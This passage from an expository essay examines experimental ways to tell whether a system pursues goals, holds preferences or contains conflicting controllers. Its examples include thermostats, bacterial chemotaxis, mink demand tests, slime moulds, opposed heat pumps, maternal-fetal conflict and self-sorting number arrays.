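Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, add an intervention to the statistics. They scramble the correlations between a system and its surroundings and see whether the system becomes less likely to survive. If it does, at least some of the information the system had about its surroundings was helping it survive.

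The first example is a rock, which has a Markov blanket but fails this test. If someone moved rocks at random between fields, they would be no more likely to crumble within a year. Hurricanes, unlike rocks, need a constant flow of energy, but they would also do about as well over the next hour if someone swapped them between stretches of warm ocean. A bird that stores food passes the test because it remembers where its stores are, so it would be more likely to starve within the year if someone moved it to a random part of the forest.

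Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure survival by the entropy of the system's state, and count lower entropy as better. Only a small fraction of the possible arrangements of a bacterium's atoms make a living bacterium, so a system whose state is very uncertain is probably dead. They acknowledge that low entropy doesn't guarantee survival, since a system can be reliably in a state where it cannot maintain itself.

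A simulated agent shows how they separate useful information from the rest. Food is equally likely to be in any of five places in a row. The agent starts in the middle, knows where the food is, and can eat it from one place away. Specifying one place out of five takes 2.32 bits. But the agent can eat immediately if the food is in any of the three middle places, so all it needs to know is whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or nearby. These have probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, which gives

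0.2 × 2.32 + 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.6 × 0.74 = 1.37 bits

Scrambling the other 0.95 bits does not affect survival. Scrambling everything raises the agent's entropy by 22.1 bits after five steps. In a variation, the agent moves away from food, so its information shortens its life and has negative value.

Moving a system once tests only the information it already has about its surroundings. A bacterium moved to a new part of its dish can sense the chemicals there and start again, so it might lose little from the move. For such cases, Kolchinsky and Wolpert have a second version of the test, which continually scrambles the information the system receives from its surroundings.

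The thermostat would fail both versions, because its survival doesn't depend on the room's temperature. But the method allows other measures of success, such as how steady the room's temperature is. Suppose it is 2 °C outside and someone feeds the thermostat a recording of its sensor from a day when it was 5 °C outside. The heater will run 75 per cent of the time, as it did that day, and the room will cool to 17 °C. This is another way of giving the sensor a false reading, and the experimenter must already know which outcome matters.

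Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that the test could also find boundaries, by trying different ways of dividing the world into system and surroundings and looking for those that score highest. If the boundary around the bird also includes its food stores, for example, the bird's memory of them is information about something inside the system. Moving the bird and its stores together to another forest would do less harm than moving the bird alone, so the score should be higher when the system is just the bird.

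This search is left for future work, and it would be a large one. Twenty parts can be divided into a system and its surroundings in more than a million ways, and each division needs its own scrambling. The result also depends on the length of the test. The bird would lose almost nothing in a test that lasted an hour instead of a year, because it wouldn't have time to starve.

The result also depends on the choice of surroundings. The hurricane counts as uninformed only because every swap moves it to another warm sea. If the swaps included cold seas and the test ran for several days, many hurricanes would die out, and their original position over warm water would count as useful information. Kolchinsky and Wolpert propose choosing the starting conditions that maximise the score, which would favour swaps that include cold seas. To avoid mistaking a hurricane for a bird, the experimenter would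 also have to check whether anything in the hurricane changes to keep it over warm water.

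## How the response changes with the size of the interference

Most of the tests so far used interference of only one or two sizes. Repeating a test with larger and larger interference gives a response curve, a graph of what the system does against the size of the interference. An experimenter needs one curve for the outcome and another for the effort, the output the system uses to act on the outcome, because the outcome may hardly change while the effort rises steeply.

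### A spring, a thermostat and a forager

The block on two springs has the simplest curves. Until a spring reaches its limit, each extra centimetre of displacement at the end of the weak spring moves the block a small, fixed distance and increases the force from the stiff spring by a fixed amount, so both curves are straight lines.

The heated room's curves bend where the heater reaches full power:

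| Air outside | Average heating | Room with the thermostat | Room with the plain heater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 °C | 1,000 watts | about 20 °C | 25 °C |
| 5 °C | 1,500 watts | about 20 °C | 20 °C |
| 0 °C | 2,000 watts | about 20 °C | 15 °C |
| −5 °C | 2,000 watts | 15 °C | 10 °C |
| −10 °C | 2,000 watts | 10 °C | 5 °C |

Below 0 °C, the room with the thermostat cools by one degree for every degree the weather does, just like the room with the plain heater. This part of the curve shows how much the weather affects the room when the heater can't compensate any further. With the smoothly varying heater, whose loop gain was 50, the room cools by 1/51 of a degree per degree before the bend and by one degree after it. Dividing the second slope by the first gives 51, which is one more than the loop gain, so the experimenter can work out the gain without disconnecting anything.

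A bend doesn't prove that there is a controller, though. If someone pushes a heavy box on a rough floor with increasing force, friction matches the push exactly up to a maximum, and then the box slides. The box's position, like the room's temperature, stays constant until the opposing force reaches its maximum. But the room returns to 20 °C when the weather improves, whereas the box stays where it is when the pushing stops.

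A foraging animal has several ways to respond. Suppose a rat's favourite food is behind a weighted door, a longer route leads to the same food, and some plainer food is available without effort. Using made-up scores, give the favourite food 10 and the plainer food 3, then subtract 4 for taking the longer route or 1 for every 100 grams the door weighs. A rat that always takes the option with the highest score pushes harder as the door gets heavier, up to 400 grams, and then takes the longer route instead. If the door weighs more than 700 grams and the experimenter lengthens the route until its deduction is more than 7, the rat settles for the plainer food.

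The rat was still getting its favourite food at 400 grams, but someone who measured only the force on the door would think it had given up. The switching points also show the rat's trade-offs, which have no equivalent in the thermostat. It treats the longer route as equivalent to pushing a 400-gram door, and it would push up to 700 grams to get its favourite food instead of the plainer one.

A fixed sequence of responses could produce the same behaviour, as with the headless frog that wipes with one foot and then the other. The experimenter can check by shortening the longer route until it takes only as much effort as pushing 200 grams. A rat that compares the effort of the two routes should now stop pushing at 200 grams, while a rat following a fixed sequence would still stop at 400.

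### How people respond to cold

The human body has two responses to cold, and the one that starts at the lower body temperature uses more energy. Badjatia (2012) reports in *Shivering* that in healthy people the blood vessels near the skin narrow when body temperature falls to 36.5 °C, and shivering starts at 35.5 °C. Narrowing the vessels takes little energy, as *Sex Difference in Cold Perception of Adult Humans* notes. It slows the loss of heat, whereas shivering produces heat.

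Shivering can increase heat production about fivefold, according to *Severe hypoglycemia reduces the shivering threshold in rabbits*, but people can keep up even a threefold increase for only three or four hours before their muscles tire. Someone who produces 80 watts at rest could therefore produce about 400 watts for a short time or 240 watts for a few hours. Because the limit depends on duration, cold that a person withstands for an hour may overcome them by the end of the day, and a response curve for shivering has to include how long the cold lasted.

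The order of the two responses is less clear when researchers measure the temperature of the surroundings instead of the body. In *An Individualized, Perception-Based Protocol to Investigate Human Physiological Responses to Cooling*, volunteers' blood vessels narrowed at an average water temperature of 21.6 °C and their first shivers came at 20.5 °C, a difference that was not statistically significant. Sustained shivering began at 14.6 °C. Individuals' first shivers came anywhere between 31 °C and 15 °C. One likely reason the first shivers came so early is that cold skin alone can cause mild, intermittent shivering. *Reliability and validity of methods in the assessment of cold-induced shivering thermogenesis* attributes continuous, intense shivering to cooling of both the skin and the core.

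The body could use the less demanding response first without anything in it comparing how demanding the responses are. A house would do the same if one thermostat turned on a small heater below 20 °C and another turned on a large heater below 18 °C. This fits Romanovsky's view that separate loops regulate body temperature.

Someone who shivers less than other people may start shivering at a lower temperature, or may respond less to each further degree of cooling. *Human cold habituation* calls these the threshold and the slope of the response, and says that either can change as people get used to the cold. Researchers often attribute a change in threshold to the central nervous system, and a change in slope to the tissues that carry out the response. Measuring the response at a single temperature can't distinguish the two.

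A failure to stay warm is also weak evidence that the cold was severe. *Severe hypoglycemia* points out that accidental hypothermia more often results from mild cold combined with a failure of regulation, often caused by drugs, especially alcohol. Testing someone only after several drinks would therefore give a misleading curve of how their response changes with the severity of the cold.

### Recovery time in bacteria

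In *E. coli*, the size of a stimulus affects both the strength and the duration of the response. Berg and Tedesco (1975), in *Transient response to chemotactic stimuli in Escherichia coli*, stuck cells to glass by their flagella, so that each motor turned the cell's body instead of the flagellum. The cells normally reversed direction about once a second, but they spun in one direction for many seconds after the researchers added an attractant.

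The time cells take to recover is proportional to the change in the fraction of receptors that have attractant bound to them, as Block, Segall and Berg (1983), in *Adaptation Kinetics in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, report in summarising this and other work. That fraction is

occupancy = C / (K + C)

where C is the concentration of the attractant and K is the concentration that fills half the receptors. For the attractant Block and colleagues used, K is 0.14 millimoles per litre. The rule then predicts these recovery times, with the first step as the unit:

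| Change in concentration (millimoles per litre) | Change in occupancy | Predicted recovery time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.14 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0 to 1.4 | 0.91 | 1.8 |
| 0.14 to 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 1.4 to 1.54 | 0.008 | 0.015 |

Three of the four steps add the same amount of attractant, but the predicted times differ by a factor of 66. Making the first step ten times larger less than doubles the time. The shape of a response curve therefore depends on how the experimenter measures the size of the interference, and the most convenient measure may not be the one the system responds to.

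A bacterium's response lasts from a few seconds for very small stimuli to about ten minutes for a large dose of the amino acid aspartate, according to *The Role of Adaptation in Bacterial Speed Races*. The response's strength soon reaches a maximum as the stimulus grows. Berg (1988), in *A Physicist Looks at Bacterial Chemotaxis*, estimates that filling one more of a cell's 600 or so aspartate receptors briefly raises the fraction of time its motor turns in the running direction by about 0.1. That fraction is normally about a half, so if the effects added up, filling five more receptors would stop the cell tumbling. Beyond that, a stronger stimulus can only make the response last longer. Berg adds that bacteria in the wild never meet such large, sudden changes, because diffusion smooths them out.

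The response also depends on the direction of the change. A large increase in attractant stops the tumbling for minutes, while a large increase in repellent makes the cell tumble for only several seconds. Block and colleagues changed the attractant concentration gradually and found that it had to fall two to three times as fast as it rose to have a comparable effect. Berg reports that the cells don't respond if the concentration falls slowly enough. Testing only slow decreases would suggest that the bacteria don't respond to the attractant at all.

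Neumann, Vladimirov and colleagues (2014), in *Imprecision of Adaptation in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis*, measured signalling activity inside cells after adding each of eight attractants. With all eight, activity recovered less fully after stronger stimuli, probably because each receptor has only four or five places for the chemical tags that offset the attractant. When most of those places are full, the cell has little capacity left to compensate, like a heater close to full power, although recovery declines gradually as the stimulus grows.

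Incomplete recovery may benefit the bacteria. With the amino acids serine and cysteine, recovery worsened over the same range of concentrations that slowed their growth. Cells that fail to recover keep swimming straight and follow gradients poorly, so Neumann and colleagues suggest that this failure may have evolved to stop bacteria gathering where the concentration is harmful. They present this as speculation, but it gives experimenters a reason not to assume that weaker compensation always results from a lack of capacity.

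### Reorganising after ordinary correction fails

The thermostat keeps the same rule however far the temperature falls. In *Design for a Brain* (1952), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby described a system that can change its rule, which he called ultrastable. Such a system has essential variables, which must stay within limits for it to survive. A second feedback loop acts only when one of these variables goes outside its limits, and it keeps changing the rule that the first loop follows until the variable stays within them.

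Ashby built a machine of this kind, the homeostat, out of four connected units. Each had a pivoting magnet whose position affected the currents in the other units. If a magnet swung too far, a switch in its unit moved to another of 25 arbitrary settings, so the machine had 390,625 possible combinations. When Ashby reversed a connection so that it pushed a magnet in the wrong direction instead of correcting it, the magnets swung too far and the switches changed settings until the machine was stable again.

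An ordinary thermostat controlling a heat pump that can either warm or cool a room never recovers from crossed wires, as with the rewired heater. An ultrastable one would pick a new rule at random whenever the room went below 15 °C or above 25 °C. If one rule in ten worked, it would need ten tries on average to find one, and about one time in twenty it would still not have found one after 28. The second loop needs no information about what went wrong, but it only helps if it finds a working rule before the room is seriously damaged.

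This kind of controller can also make things worse. In extreme cold, the heat pump might be too weak to keep the room at 15 °C, even with the right rule. The second loop would then discard a good rule, because it responds only to the temperature and not to the reason for it.

Tests with small interference don't detect ultrastability, because only the first loop acts. To detect it, an experimenter can apply a small push, then a very large one, and then the small push again. The ordinary thermostat responds to both small pushes in the same way, while an ultrastable one may respond differently the second time. An overstretched spring also responds differently afterwards, but it has no process that would make its new response keep an essential variable within limits. The experimenter should therefore check whether the system's new response does this.

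### The share of pushes from which a system returns

A system can fail to hold a variable during an interference and still return afterwards, as the heated room does after a severe frost. It can also leave its basin of attraction and never return, which *The ground of optimization* describes as the system dying. The experimenter can tell these apart only by removing the interference and waiting.

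Menck, Heitzig and colleagues (2013), in *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm*, propose measuring how much a system can withstand by the volume of its basin. In practice, researchers choose a range of possible states, start a model of the system from states picked at random in that range, and count how many return:

basin stability = number that return / number of random starts

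With 500 starts, the standard error (the typical error from random sampling) is less than 0.023, however many variables the system has.

For the program that finds the square root of two with a step size of 0.05, the basin extends about 3.46 on either side of zero. If the target set contains both roots, the basin stability is about 0.69 when the starting estimates come from between −5 and 5, and about 0.35 when they come from between −10 and 10. Since the same program gives both values, a basin stability means little unless the researchers also state which pushes they considered. Menck and colleagues acknowledge that the measure contains no information about the disturbances a system will actually meet, and suggest giving more weight to the likely ones.

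Their model of the Amazon rainforest shows why small pushes are a poor guide to large ones. Trees return water to the air and so increase the rainfall they depend on. In the model, if the fraction of land under forest, C, is above a critical level, it changes at the rate

rC(1 − C) − xC

where r is the growth rate and x the death rate. Below the critical level, only the death term remains and the forest disappears. With r at 1 and x at 0.2, the forest settles at a cover of 0.8. In a wet climate with a critical level of 0.2, it can recover after losing almost three quarters of its trees. In a dry climate with a critical level of 0.7, losing slightly more than an eighth is fatal.

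A small loss, from 0.8 to 0.75, would not reveal this difference. The forest recovers along exactly the same path in both climates, because the critical level doesn't affect the equation for covers above it. But 80% of starting covers between 0 and 1 lead back to forest in the wet climate, and only 30% do in the dry one. The model is deliberately simple, and Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *From the Amazon rainforest to human body cells* (2013) notes that forests tip so rarely that there is little data to test it with.

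The two measures can rank systems in opposite orders. Menck and colleagues simulated networks of 100 oscillators that could synchronise, and made the connections increasingly random. As the randomness increased, the networks became better at staying synchronised by the standard measure, which considers only small pushes, but their basin stability fell.

Counting every return equally can also mislead, since a room may get back to 20 °C only after its pipes have frozen. *Constrained basin stability for studying transient phenomena in dynamical systems* (van Kan, Jegminat and colleagues, 2016) makes the measure depend on what happens during the return, including how long it takes.

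Like Lee and McShea's scores for persistence and plasticity, basin stability doesn't distinguish seeking a state from merely returning to it. Menck and colleagues introduce it with the example of a marble rolling through honey on a curved track.

### From effort to preference

The LessWrong commenter asked how anyone can tell whether a cell wants something if it responds differently to different sizes of interference. A graded response isn't enough to show wanting, since a spring also pulls harder the further it stretches. Wanting doesn't require a graded response either. Someone who jumps out of the way of a car would jump no harder for a lorry, and a bacterium stops tumbling completely in response to a wide range of stimuli.

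A weak response is also poor evidence of a weak goal, because the system may only have a limited capacity to respond. *Phenotypic diversity and temporal variability in a bacterial signaling network revealed by single-cell FRET* explains that a cell's recovery time after a large dose of attractant depends on the size of the dose, how many tags the enzyme CheR has to add, and how fast it adds them. A cell with little CheR therefore recovers slowly.

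One way to separate wanting from ability is to keep the task the same and change what it leads to. If a rat pushes a 500-gram door to reach cheese but not to reach sawdust, its strength can't explain the difference. The thermostat doesn't allow a similar comparison. When keeping the room at 20 °C takes more heat, the system supplies it until the heater reaches full power. That limit shows how powerful the heater is, but not whether the system prefers a warm room to anything else.

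### What mink will push for

Animal welfare scientists use this idea in demand tests. They make something harder and harder for an animal to reach, usually by adding weight to a door or requiring more lever presses, and record how hard the animal will work to get it.

Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough (2001), in *Frustrations of fur-farmed mink*, investigated whether farmed mink miss activities that their cages prevent. Farmers keep mink in wire cages about 90 centimetres long, with a nest box, food and water. Wild mink patrol territories kilometres long, use several nests and dive for prey. Defenders of fur farming cited the animals' good health and successful breeding as evidence that mink had adapted to captivity.

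The researchers' manuscript, *The welfare of fur-farmed mink*, describes the experiment in detail. Eight male and eight female mink each lived alone in a standard farm cage that led to seven compartments:

- a pool measuring 1.5 by 0.5 metres, with water 20 centimetres deep
- a raised platform at the top of a two-metre vertical tunnel
- new objects every day, such as packaging or a traffic cone
- a second nest site, made of hay
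- toys to chew and handle, such as tennis balls
- a plastic tunnel
- nothing at all, to show how much the mink valued extra space by itself

The weight on the doors to the mink's compartments ranged from zero to 1.25 kilograms in steps of 250 grams, with seven days at each weight. Equipment recorded the mink's use of the compartments day and night. The mink could reach what was in the compartments only by pushing through these doors, so they couldn't make up for a missed swim elsewhere.

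The researchers calculated the value of each compartment in four ways. Total expenditure is the weight pushed over the whole experiment, and the reservation price is the heaviest door the animal would open. Consumer surplus, economists' measure of the benefit to buyers, is the area under a graph of demand against door weight. Elasticity is how steeply visits fall as the weight rises, with both on logarithmic scales. In a made-up example, if doubling the weight cuts visits from 20 a day to 16, the elasticity is −0.32. If it cuts them to 5, the elasticity is −2, which suggests that the animal can easily do without the compartment.

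The pool came first on all four measures. Milius reports in *Consumer survey* that the mink pushed 17 per cent more weight in total to reach the pool than the hay nest, which came second.

In a second experiment, the researchers denied seven male and seven female mink access to the pool, the hay nest, the empty compartment or food, each for 24 hours, and measured cortisol, a stress hormone, in their urine. Cortisol rose by 50 per cent without food and 34 per cent without the pool, but did not rise when the mink lost access to the hay nest or the empty compartment.

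According to the manuscript, the effects of losing the pool and losing food did not differ significantly. However, it gives a t of 2.47 for this comparison, which would normally be significant with 14 animals, so either the figure or the conclusion seems to be wrong. Cortisol also helps to regulate metabolism, and the mink whose activity increased most when they lost the pool had the largest rises in cortisol, so some of the rise may have come from moving about more. The evidence from the doors is stronger than the evidence from cortisol.

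Male mink are much heavier than females, so they need less effort to open the same door, and a comparison between animals would partly measure strength. Comparing the same animal's responses to different compartments avoids this problem. The number of visits is a less reliable measure, because a mink could respond to a heavy door by coming less often and staying longer. The range of door weights may also have been too narrow, since any mink that still opened the pool door at 1.25 kilograms might have opened a heavier one.

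Mason and colleagues conclude that caging mink on farms causes frustration, mainly by preventing them from swimming. Their experiment better supports the narrower claim that losing a pool frustrates mink. The mink had grown up on a farm without a pool, but they had been using one for weeks before the researchers shut them out. Never having had a pool may affect mink differently.

A system can also expend more effort on one thing than another without preferring it. Suppose a building has one thermostat that controls a 2,000-watt heater and another that controls a 1,000-watt heater in a different room. The building would use more power to warm the first room, although nothing in it compares the two. The mink could visit every compartment on the same day, so separate drives for swimming and nesting, each with its own limit, might have produced similar results. A more direct test of preference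 would let a mink choose only one compartment to visit each day.

### Slime moulds and consistent choices

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell that can spread over several centimetres as it searches for food. The review *Thoughts from the forest floor* reports that the mould consistently picks the better of two options when they differ in only one respect, such as food concentration, temperature or light level. The review adds that simply moving towards or away from a stimulus would be enough to explain most of these choices. The mould could reach the richer food because that food attracts it more strongly, much as an iron filing moves to the stronger of two magnets.

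Conflicting considerations make a better test. *Decision Making in Plants* cites experiments in which reaching a source of nutrients exposed the mould to danger, and describes its behaviour as a sophisticated trade-off. In *Decision-making without a brain*, Reid, MacDonald and colleagues (2016) used the two-armed bandit problem, in which the chooser must sample two options to learn which gives the greater reward. They found that the mould compares the relative quality of the options and combines information from repeated samples. An experimenter could measure trade-offs like these by finding how much more food it takes to offset a given amount of danger.

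Exchange rates are useful only if they stay the same when other options appear. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* reports that the slime mould's preference between foods changes when researchers add another food. For example, a mould might choose food A over food B in 60 trials out of 100, but choose B more often than A once a third food, worse than either, is also available. This violates independence from irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding a worse option shouldn't change how the chooser ranks the others. People also violate it, but colonies of *Temnothorax* ants choosing a new nest do not, at least in some situations.

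A mould that chooses in this way still seeks food, and would still grow round a barrier to get it. But it has no single ranking of foods that predicts its choices regardless of what else is available. Alternatively, the third food may be relevant to the choice. It might indicate that food in the area is poor, or the mould might spread over two foods at once because together they provide a better diet. The experimenter would have to rule out these explanations before calling the choice inconsistent.

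Choices between pairs have to be consistent as well. If an animal prefers the pool to the hay and the hay to the toys, it should prefer the pool to the toys. Three options make a weak test, because coin tosses would give a consistent order three times out of four. The mink's seven compartments make 21 pairs, and coin tosses would put all seven in a consistent order only about once in 416 attempts. Animals make mistakes and their needs change during the day, so the experimenter would have to offer each pair several times, in a different order each time, with the animal equally hungry and rested.

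## Detecting conflict between two goal-directed subsystems

An animal whose choices don't fit any single ranking of its options may contain subsystems that seek different things. The LessWrong commenter also asked whether an observer could detect conflict between two such subsystems. Two subsystems conflict if they act to bring the same variable, or two tightly linked variables, to values that can't both hold.

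Powers gave a similar definition in his 1973 book *Behavior: The Control of Perception*, which the blog post *Powers on Conflict in Control Systems* (2013) quotes. He defined conflict as two control systems acting to keep the same quantity at different reference values, so that neither can remove its own error without causing an error for the other. His example is two people who reach opposite sides of a swing door at once. Each person feels the door move the wrong way and pushes harder, whereas two rocks that rolled into each other would stop.

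Two systems can also conflict when they control different variables that are linked. For example, warming a room lowers its relative humidity, so a thermostat set to 20 °C can conflict with a device that heats the room to keep the air drier than it would be at 20 °C. Replacing that device with a dehumidifier that dries the air without warming it would end the conflict.

*Perceptual Control Theory* (Powers, Abbott and colleagues, 2011) describes a computer demonstration in which one slider changes a ball's position, shape and tilt at once. Separate disturbances act on these three variables, and the participant can hold only one variable steady. If two people's movements of the slider were added together, and one person wanted the ball centred while the other wanted it round, they would be in conflict even though they were trying to control different variables. A second slider that affected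 position and shape in different proportions would let both succeed.

### Opposition without conflict

Two systems can affect each other without being in conflict. A refrigerator in the heated room might give out 100 watts of heat. The thermostat then runs the heater a little less, and both the room and the inside of the refrigerator stay at their reference values.

Opposed forces don't prove conflict, because they can serve one goal. The biceps bends the elbow and the triceps straightens it, but someone carrying a full tray through a crowd may tense both, so that two large forces nearly cancel. This stiffens the arm, so it moves less if someone bumps into it. If the person then decides to bend the elbow, the triceps relaxes. In contrast, if two people are pushing a swing door from opposite sides and one pushes harder, the other would push back.

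Spinal reflexes are a harder case because they resist changes in a muscle's length, so they seem to conflict with any voluntary movement. Powers and colleagues reply that the brain can change the reflex's reference value instead of overpowering the reflex. The reflex then helps to bring about the new position.

### Two heat pumps in one room

Now replace the heater in the heated room with two powerful heat pumps, each of which can warm or cool the air. Each has its own proportional controller with a gain of 50, but one has a reference value of 20 °C and the other 24 °C. As before, v is the room temperature, d is the temperature outside, and each output, o, is in degrees of warming, with one degree equal to 100 watts:

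o₁ = 50(20 − v)

o₂ = 50(24 − v)

v = o₁ + o₂ + d

Solving these gives

v = (50 × 20 + 50 × 24 + d) / (1 + 50 + 50) = (2,200 + d) / 101

When it is 0 °C outside, the room settles at 21.8 °C. The first output is about −89 and the second about +111, so the first pump removes 8,900 watts of heat while the second supplies 11,100.

A single controller with a gain of 100 and a reference value of 22 °C would give the same equation for v. With either arrangement, the room would be at 21.8 °C and would warm by 0.1 °C if the outside air warmed by 10 °C. An observer with only thermometers would find one good controller that seemed to aim at 22 °C. But the single controller's output is only about 22, or 2,200 watts.

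The observer therefore has to measure effort. *Control Systems With A Priori Intentions Register Environmental Disturbances A Posteriori* (Hershberger, 1998) makes a similar point about a home where the temperature stays near 72 °F and the fuel bill shows how cold the weather has been. With the two heat pumps, the bill would be far too high for the weather.

The sociologist Kent McClelland used computer models to study groups of controllers in this position. He argued in 2004 that they can stabilise a shared variable at a "virtual reference level", which may differ from every controller's own reference. The two pumps do this at about 22 °C. Together they also resist the weather about twice as well as either would alone, so a steady variable is not evidence that the systems controlling it agree.

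Powers warned that conflict becomes more violent as the control systems get better, and this follows from the equations. If each gain were 500 instead of 50, the room would be at 22.0 °C and the outputs would be about −989 and +1,011. Each output is roughly equal in size to the gain multiplied by half the difference between the reference values.

Integral controllers would be even worse. With k at 2 per hour, the room would settle at 22 °C, so each controller would have a constant error of two degrees. One controller's output would rise by 400 watts every hour and the other's would fall by 400 watts, until one of the pumps reached its limit.

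### When both pumps reach their limits

Suppose each pump can supply at most 60 degrees of heating or cooling, which is 6,000 watts, and the outside air is at 22 °C. The first controller calls for 100 degrees of cooling and the second for 100 degrees of heating. Each pump delivers 60, so the two cancel, and the room is at 22 °C only because the outside air is. If the outside air warms by half a degree, the room does too.

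| Air outside | Pump set to 20 °C | Pump set to 24 °C | Room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C | 3,900 watts of cooling | 6,000 watts of heating | 20.8 °C |
| 20 °C | 5,900 watts of cooling | 6,000 watts of heating | 21.2 °C |
| 21.5 °C | 6,000 watts of cooling | 6,000 watts of heating | 21.5 °C |
| 22.5 °C | 6,000 watts of cooling | 6,000 watts of heating | 22.5 °C |
| 30 °C | 6,000 watts of cooling | 5,300 watts of heating | 22.9 °C |

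When the outdoor temperature rises from 0 °C to 20 °C, the room warms by only 0.4 °C, but when it rises from 21.5 °C to 22.5 °C, the room warms by a full degree. An ordinary heated room shows the opposite pattern, holding its temperature in mild weather but not in severe cold. Here, severe weather brings one pump back below its limit, so that pump can compensate.

The range without compensation runs from 21.2 °C to 22.8 °C. Its width is the difference between the reference values minus twice the ratio of the limit to the gain, or 4 − 2.4 = 1.6 degrees. An experimenter who used only large interference would miss this range.

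Powers thought inner conflict does its worst damage in much the same way, by disabling parts of the brain's control systems. *Powers on Conflict in Control Systems* adds a case in which the conflict is between signals instead of forces. A blindfolded player in a game of "hot and cold" hears one friend guiding him to a red ball and another guiding him to a green one. He can follow either friend if he can tell their voices apart, but otherwise he may reach neither ball.

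### Switching off one side

The simplest experiment is to switch off each pump in turn, in the earlier version without limits and with 0 °C outside. When the pump set to 20 °C is off, the room warms from 21.8 °C to 23.5 °C, and the other pump's output falls from 111 to 24. When the pump set to 24 °C is off, the room cools to 19.6 °C, and the other pump changes from cooling to gentle heating.

If two pumps were both set to 22 °C, each would supply 11 degrees of heating. If one stopped, the room would cool by only 0.2 of a degree and the other pump's output would double. A system works harder when a partner is removed and less when an opponent is removed.

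Each sign of conflict has other possible causes:

| Sign | What the experimenter has to measure | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Large opposed outputs with little net effect | Each output separately | Muscles that stiffen a joint, or two stretched springs |
| A range in which small interference goes uncorrected | The variable at finely spaced levels of interference, and both outputs | One thermostat that heats below 20 °C, cools above 24 °C and does nothing in between |
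| A shift in the variable when one side stops | The variable and the remaining output, with each side off in turn | A controller working against a steady load, such as an open window |

Changing a reference value helps to rule out the steady load. If someone turns the second pump up from 24 °C to 25 °C, the room warms by half a degree and the first pump adds another 2,500 watts of cooling. Cold air coming through a window would also remove more heat from the warmer room, but only about 50 watts more.

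Two stretched springs pass all these tests, since moving the end of one makes the other pull harder. The experimenter therefore has to show separately that each side is a controller, for instance by giving its sensor a false reading. It's best to do this with the other side switched off, which also reveals each side's reference value. If the two systems can't both reach their reference values at once, they will be in conflict whenever they run together.

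### Heating against cooling in buildings

Building engineers look for this kind of conflict because a room can stay comfortable for years while its heating and cooling systems cancel each other out. In the 2000s, researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published 28 rules for detecting faults in air-handling units, the machines that heat, cool and circulate air in large buildings. The rules use control signals and temperatures that the units already record, for example to check whether the heating and cooling valves are open at the same time.

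Checking the control signals misses a heating valve that leaks when its signal is at zero, but comparing the air temperature before and after the heating coil will find the leak. A leaking valve wastes energy as a conflict does, but the heating side has no goal. If someone lowers the cooling system's temperature setting, the valve goes on leaking much as before, whereas a heating controller would open its valve further.

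Some buildings also heat and cool the same air on purpose. To dry the air, a unit may cool it until water condenses and then reheat it to a comfortable temperature. The cooling controls humidity and the reheating controls temperature, and both variables can reach their reference values.

The settings on the controllers can be misleading too. Suppose both heat pumps are set to 22 °C, but one's sensor reads two degrees too high and the other's reads two degrees too low. They will behave exactly like the pumps set to 20 °C and 24 °C.

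Engineers usually prevent conflict by leaving a gap between the two thresholds, so that heating stops at, say, 20 °C and cooling starts only at 24 °C. The model animal that warmed itself below 36.5 °C and cooled itself above 37.5 °C had such a gap, so its two separate loops never opposed each other. If its thresholds were swapped, both loops would run at any temperature between them.

### Mother and fetus

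The evolutionary biologist David Haig proposed in *Genetic Conflicts in Human Pregnancy* (1993) that a mother and her fetus are partly in conflict over how much food the fetus gets. A gene in the mother is equally likely to be in each of her children, but a gene in the fetus has only a one-in-two chance of being in a full sibling. Natural selection should therefore favour fetal genes that make the fetus take somewhat more from the mother than would best spread her own genes.

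Haig's main hormonal example was human placental lactogen, which the placenta releases into the mother's blood, a gram or more a day by late pregnancy. He suggested that it makes her tissues respond less to insulin, so her blood sugar stays high for longer after meals and more of it reaches the fetus. The mother compensates by producing more insulin. On this account, high levels of hormones have small effects because the hormones largely cancel each other out. Gestational diabetes develops when the mother can't produce enough insulin to keep up, which corresponds to one heat pump reaching its limit before the other.

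Large amounts of a placental hormone with a small effect are weak evidence of conflict, since the hormone might just be weak. A better test would be to see what happens without it, as in a few pregnancies where the placenta lacked working genes for the hormone. Several of these pregnancies seemed normal. This counts against the idea that the hormone would have a large effect if nothing opposed it, although the placenta also makes a growth hormone that might have taken over.

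Later work complicates this interpretation. In 2002 Kirwan and colleagues found that changes in TNF-alpha, a protein involved in inflammation, predicted women's loss of response to insulin during pregnancy better than placental lactogen did. Experiments on mice have also shown that placental lactogen makes insulin-producing cells multiply. Because the hormone increases both the need for insulin and its supply, it looks more like part of a coordinated adjustment than one side of a conflict.

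Experiments on two mouse genes fit Haig's wider theory better. The copy of *Igf2* inherited from the father promotes fetal growth, while the copy of *Igf2r* inherited from the mother limits it by removing the growth factor that *Igf2* produces. Disabling the genes shifts weight in opposite directions, as expected in a conflict. Mice without a working *Igf2* are born at about 60 per cent of normal weight, and mice without *Igf2r* are roughly a quarter heavier than normal.

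But a car's accelerator and brake also have opposite effects, and one driver uses both. The reason to suspect conflict between these genes is that the father's copy drives growth and the mother's copy restrains it, as Haig's theory predicts. This is evidence about what natural selection favoured in each gene, but it doesn't show that either gene belongs to a system with its own reference value for fetal weight.

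### Numbers that sort themselves

A computer program avoids much of this uncertainty because the experimenter knows every rule in it. Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, studied rows of 100 numbers that put themselves in order. They meant the rows as a simple model of how cells arrange themselves into a body. Instead of one program that moves all the numbers, each number is a "cell" that follows one of three rules:

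- A bubble cell swaps with either neighbour if the two are out of order.
- An insertion cell swaps with its left neighbour if the two are out of order, but only when all the cells to its left are already in order.
- A selection cell aims first for the left end of the row. It swaps with the cell there if its own number is smaller, and otherwise aims one place further right.

The researchers scored each row by its sortedness, the percentage of cells that are in the right order relative to the cell on their left. A random row scores about 50%.

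They first interfered by making some cells faulty. The most severe fault left a cell unable to move or be moved. These are the average numbers of cells left out of order in 100 runs:

| Immovable cells | Rows of bubble cells | Rows of selection cells |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.91 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 3.72 | 1.96 |
| 3 | 5.37 | 2.91 |

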